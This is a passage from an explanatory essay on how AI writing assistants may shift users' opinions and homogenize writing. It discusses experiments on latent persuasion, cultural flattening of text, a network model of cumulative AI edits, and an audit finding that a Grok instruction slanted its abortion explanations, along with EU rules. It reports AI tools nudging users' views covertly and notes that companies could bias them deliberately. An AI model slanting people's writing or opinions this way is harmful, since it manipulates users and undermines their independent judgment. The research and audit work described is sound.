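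Bhat and colleagues propose changing the assistant itself. It would place suggestions inside the text only when the writer's direction is already clear, so that it helps finish a thought instead of supplying one. Suggestions that might change the topic or the writer's position would appear less often and off to the side. The assistant could also offer several options and show how each would alter the text, since a single polished sentence can look like the obvious way to continue.

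These changes would suit a company that had biased its assistant by accident, but they offer less protection against deliberate bias, because a company that wants to influence its users has no reason to adopt them. Naaman told Lopez that large and powerful organisations control the models and "may or may not have a viewpoint they want to embody or promote". With hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI, he added, "the dangers are being brushed aside".

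Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, a precaution that does not depend on the company's good will. It also fits the evidence that assistants influence writers early. In the 2023 experiment, the assistant's influence was visible from the first sentence, and Bhat's interviewees said suggestions arrived before they had worked out what to say. A writer who already has a draft can compare suggestions with it.

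Software could make drafting before using AI the normal order of work. *Borrowed or kept?* describes an experiment in which one version of a writing program hid the AI until participants had submitted a position and an outline of three to five points. The program then opened the AI beside a box where participants had to compare their outline with the AI's output. The experiment concerned how well people reason without help afterwards, so it doesn't test whether drafting first protects their opinions.

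Naaman's habit of drafting his thoughts first may not stop an assistant from changing people's opinions. Participants in Williams-Ceci's second experiment had stated their positions weeks before they wrote, and the assistant still shifted their views. Drafting an argument takes much more thought than ticking a number on a survey, so Naaman's habit may work better. But it also takes time, and people are unlikely to do it before answering a quick email, which is where they are most likely to encounter autocomplete.

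## Uniform views and democratic debate, and the case for auditing and regulation

Naaman's third warning is about what happens when millions of people use similar writing assistants, even if each person's views shift only slightly. According to Waldron, he said in 2023 that AI could affect society as well as individuals, through "shifts in language and opinions". By 2026 he was also calling deliberate bias "a very plausible scenario" and, according to Science News Explores, saying that AI makes people's thoughts less unique.

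The most explicit claim that AI's influence on individuals could extend to society came from a Science News reporter, not from Naaman. The reporter wrote that if many people used the same biased model, it could sway a whole population's position on a policy.

These statements claim both that the average opinion may shift towards the AI's position and that opinions may converge, so that people differ less from each other. Either can happen without the other. For example, if everyone moved half a point towards abolishing the death penalty, they would disagree as much as before. A shift would give whoever controls the AI an influence that nobody voted for, while convergence would leave fewer views to debate. So far, most of the evidence for convergence concerns how people write rather than what they believe.

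### How AI makes writing more alike

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to complete four short writing tasks in English. They described their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Of these participants, 65 received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers did not tell the model to favour American culture, but its first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas.

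To measure homogenization, the researchers used software that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style. They scored the similarity of pairs of texts on the same topic on a scale from -1 to 1. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. With AI, Indians wrote more like Americans who didn't use it, which accounted for most of the change. A program trained to tell Indian and American texts apart was also less accurate when the writers had used AI. For the email to the boss, which mentions no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%.

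Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those who used it tended to mention family gatherings, gifts and warmth. AI also enriched each Indian participant's English by one measure, increasing the variety of words they used until it matched the Americans', although their writing as a group became less distinctive.

The similarity scores come from thousands of overlapping pairs of texts by only 118 people, so the result is less precise than it looks. The Indian participants also took more of their text from the AI (53% against 42%), which may explain part of the difference between the groups. Agarwal and colleagues consider this heavier reliance part of the problem, since people who rely more on a tool are more exposed to its slant. But they measured style and cultural content, not political opinion, and someone may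 describe Diwali in vaguer terms without changing their politics.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They collected about 318,000 stories from Reddit, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 abstracts of computer science papers, most of them from 2018 to 2024. After the release of ChatGPT, the texts in all three collections became more alike in complexity. Variety also tended to fall after months with more AI-written text in the stories and abstracts, but this link was not statistically significant for the news articles. The abstracts had been growing more alike before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't be the only cause.

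A second test isolates the effect of AI better. The researchers had three language models polish 2,000 stories and abstracts written before ChatGPT. The texts kept nearly the same meaning, but in most cases the variation in their complexity fell, by 21% to 50% where the change was significant. Software was also worse at predicting an author's age, personality or party from the polished texts, and it misclassified Republicans as Democrats more often. The software was trained on unpolished writing, though, so the unfamiliar style may explain some of its mistakes. According to Nature Asia (2026), the link between negative emotion words and neuroticism remained after polishing, while the one between pronouns and extraversion weakened.

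These are strong results about style. Sourati's team goes beyond style in a separate opinion article, and USC Dornsife quotes Sourati as saying that people's perspectives and reasoning become homogenized too. This is close to Naaman's remark about thoughts, but results from polishing texts without changing their meaning can't show that the writers think differently.

### How small edits could add up

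In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to turn human-written posts and arguments on contested topics into better posts while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. They used software to rate the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Gemma 3, a Google model, moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against".

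Models from different companies mostly leaned in the same directions. This supports the warning about convergence, because switching to another company's assistant would not restore much variety. If some companies deliberately gave their assistants a conservative slant and others a liberal one, their users' views might drift apart instead.

To work out what such edits could do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread. In each round, people form a new opinion by averaging their original view with the views in the posts they read. The AI edits the posts before anyone reads them.

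Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, meaning undecided. They give this starting view a weight of 0.2 and other people's posts a weight of 0.8. The AI moves every post a fifth of the way towards 0.8, the opinion it treats as neutral, so the first post moves from 0.5 to 0.56. Its readers end the round at (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.56), or 0.548. They write their next posts from this new position, and the AI edits those too.

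| Round | Opinion before writing | Post after the AI's edit | Opinion after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.560 | 0.548 |
| 2 | 0.548 | 0.598 | 0.579 |
| 3 | 0.579 | 0.623 | 0.598 |
| Eventually | 0.633 | 0.667 | 0.633 |

Opinion settles near 0.63, where the pull of people's starting views balances the push from the AI. The first edit moved a post by 0.06, but the final shift is 0.13, about 2.2 times as large. In general, if *s* is the weight on the starting view and *a* is the fraction of the way the AI moves each post, the final shift equals the first edit multiplied by (1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*), which here is 0.8 / 0.36.

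The result depends heavily on how stubborn people are. If they gave their starting view a weight of 0.5, the final shift would be 0.05, which is smaller than the first edit. In the model, opinions move because readers take the edited post for the writer's real view, so the AI doesn't have to persuade the person who uses it. Latent persuasion, which changes the writer's own mind, would add to the shift.

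The formula rests on several other assumptions:

- The AI edits every post, and always pulls towards the same point.
- Everyone is equally stubborn, and influence is balanced, so nobody's posts count for more than anyone else's overall.
- People never forget or revise their starting view, and no outside events affect them.
- Readers don't discount a post because they suspect that AI wrote part of it.

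Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions by simulating opinions on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users. They gave people different levels of stubbornness, had 60% of them use AI, and based the AI's edits on how Gemma 3 had changed real posts. In the most extreme case, the long-run shift in average opinion was 8.9 times the size of the average first edit. The model shows that small edits can add up if people are as open to each other's posts as it assumes, which would have to be tested on real people.

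### Elections, trust and who talks to whom

Research on political campaigns suggests that people are harder to persuade. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that commentators overestimated AI's influence on the 2024 elections. Voters usually have long-standing loyalties, and persuasive messages must compete for their attention with everything else online. The paper cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans voted for in general elections. In another experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal effect. That result and the weak effect of eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot both count against the assumption that repeated small nudges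 must add up.

Simon and Altay are mainly concerned with fake content and targeted messages, which reach voters from outside. People have less reason to distrust a sentence they think of as their own than an advert they know somebody paid for. Naaman's experiments also covered issues such as fracking and genetically modified food, on which many people's views are probably weaker than their party loyalty. An assistant could therefore shift opinion on a policy without changing many votes. The 2024 elections took place before today's much more capable models, so they are weak evidence about the next elections.

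In a later opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts that AI chatbots can change people's minds but worries more about trust. Governments, politicians and news organisations may use AI so carelessly that people lose faith in them. People might also lose trust just because they believe politicians are using AI to meddle in elections, even if this hardly ever happens. This agrees with Naaman's first warning more than it contradicts it, although Simon's main concern is trust in institutions. It also suggests that warnings about hidden manipulation may do harm by making people more suspicious of elections and each other than the evidence justifies.

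AI could also improve debate by helping people with different views to keep talking. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) had 711 Americans discuss controversial topics in small online groups. After each of four three-minute rounds, participants could stay in their group, join another or start a new one. Some received no help, while others received one of two kinds of message suggestions from GPT-4o. "Individual" suggestions were firm arguments for the participant's own view. "Relational" suggestions were consistent with that view but also included acknowledgment of other members' opinions and attempts to find common ground.

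The researchers measured segregation by how closely opinions matched within a group, on a scale from -1 to 1. Segregation fell by 0.135 with relational suggestions and did not change significantly with individual ones. Only about 6% of participants ever changed their position, so groups became more mixed because of who joined and left. In a later experiment, telling people to be cooperative and acknowledge others' points had no detectable effect on segregation.

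This is good evidence that AI-mediated communication need not narrow debate, at least over half an hour. But the AI wrote 37% of the messages in the relational groups, and participants made no changes to almost all the suggestions they used. People with different opinions stayed together while a single model wrote much of what they said to each other, so this does not solve the homogenization of style.

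The experiment also complicates a remedy that Agarwal and colleagues propose. They recommend "design with friction", such as having an assistant ask users for writing samples before it offers suggestions, so that it can imitate each person's style. That could preserve differences in how people write. But when Huq and colleagues tailored suggestions to each person's opinion, the groups' average views moved further apart. They had told the AI to reinforce opinions even when this was divisive, and a tool that copied only someone's style might not do this harm. A company that personalizes its assistant would need to separate imitating users' style from reinforcing their opinions.

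### How an opinion audit works

Jakesch and colleagues concluded in 2023 that developers should monitor the opinions built into language technologies and engineer them more carefully. Naaman's slides from that year list "openness of models, data" and "measuring and monitoring bias" among the remedies. Both would help with an opinion audit, a systematic test of which views an AI system favours in what it writes, suggests or edits.

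It is safer to audit a model on the task people use it for than to rely on asking for its views, because the two can show different biases. Tsirtsis and colleagues compared the opinions that models expressed when asked directly with the slant they introduced when editing, and found only a moderate correlation of 0.41. On atheism, the models' answers were favourable but their edits tended to turn posts against it, so an auditor who only asked questions would have expected the wrong bias.

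Tsirtsis and colleagues did this with "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X. It uses Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to give readers background on what someone else has posted. The audit went as follows:

1. The researchers chose 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life.
2. They sent each post to Grok five times with the instructions that X uses for the feature, which are public. Grok returned three claims each time, or 1,170 in total.
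3. They had another AI model classify each claim as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.
4. They repeated the test four times, leaving out a different one of X's four guidelines for a good answer each time.

On pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. On pro-life posts, more than half supported it and only 4% opposed it. That gap alone doesn't prove bias, because the pro-life posts might have contained claims that were easier to support. The last step avoided this problem by keeping the posts the same and changing only the instructions. Most of the gap came from one guideline, which was to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant.

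The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so its author may not have intended this result. The case doesn't confirm that companies bias their tools on purpose, but it shows how easily they could. It also supports Naaman's call for openness. Outsiders could have detected the slant by testing the feature, but they could trace it to a single sentence only because the instructions were public. But openness doesn't remove bias. Anyone can download eight of the nine models in the editing study, and those eight had slants too.

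The audit was limited to posts from 2016 on one topic, and the researchers measured what Grok wrote, not whether it changed any reader's mind. Results can also go out of date quickly. LinkedIn withdrew an AI feature that improved users' posts, one of the researchers' main examples, shortly after they submitted their paper. Regular monitoring, as Naaman's slide suggests, would be more useful than a single test.

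### What regulation covers

Naaman has said less about what the law should require. In his 2023 slides, he called for "forward-looking regulation" and for educating policymakers and the public, and the team behind that year's experiments called for public discussion of how to regulate the technology. Neither proposed a specific rule. In 2021 he expressed doubts about congressional hearings, but the hearings were about social media, so his doubts are weak evidence of his view of AI regulation.

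The European Union already has rules on labelling and manipulation, but they are poorly suited to biased writing assistants. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that the biases they found are legal. Their description of the EU's AI Act as not yet in force is out of date, since the Act entered into force in August 2024 and its provisions apply in stages.

Under Article 50 of the Act, organisations that publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose the use of AI. The duty has applied since August 2026. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, which would exempt most newspaper articles written with autocomplete. People who use AI for private purposes are also exempt. Companies that make AI tools must mark the output so that software can recognise it, unless the tool only helps with standard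 editing or doesn't substantially change the user's meaning. It is unclear whether moving a post by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as substantial. Even a label on every message would show only that someone had used AI, without showing the direction of the AI's bias.

Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that secretly biased its assistant might meet the first part of this test, but significant harm would be much harder to prove. Naaman worries about small shifts in the opinions of very many people, and a regulator might struggle to identify anyone whom such a shift had seriously harmed.

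The Act also has stricter rules for AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. Makers of writing assistants don't describe their products that way, and a maker who did intend such influence would have good reason not to say so.

The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, comes closest to requiring an opinion audit. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would treat biased editing as such a risk without proof that it affects public debate or voting. The law applies to large platforms and search engines, so it could apply to Grok's explanations on X but not to autocomplete in a word processor or email program, the kind of tool Naaman's experiments tested.
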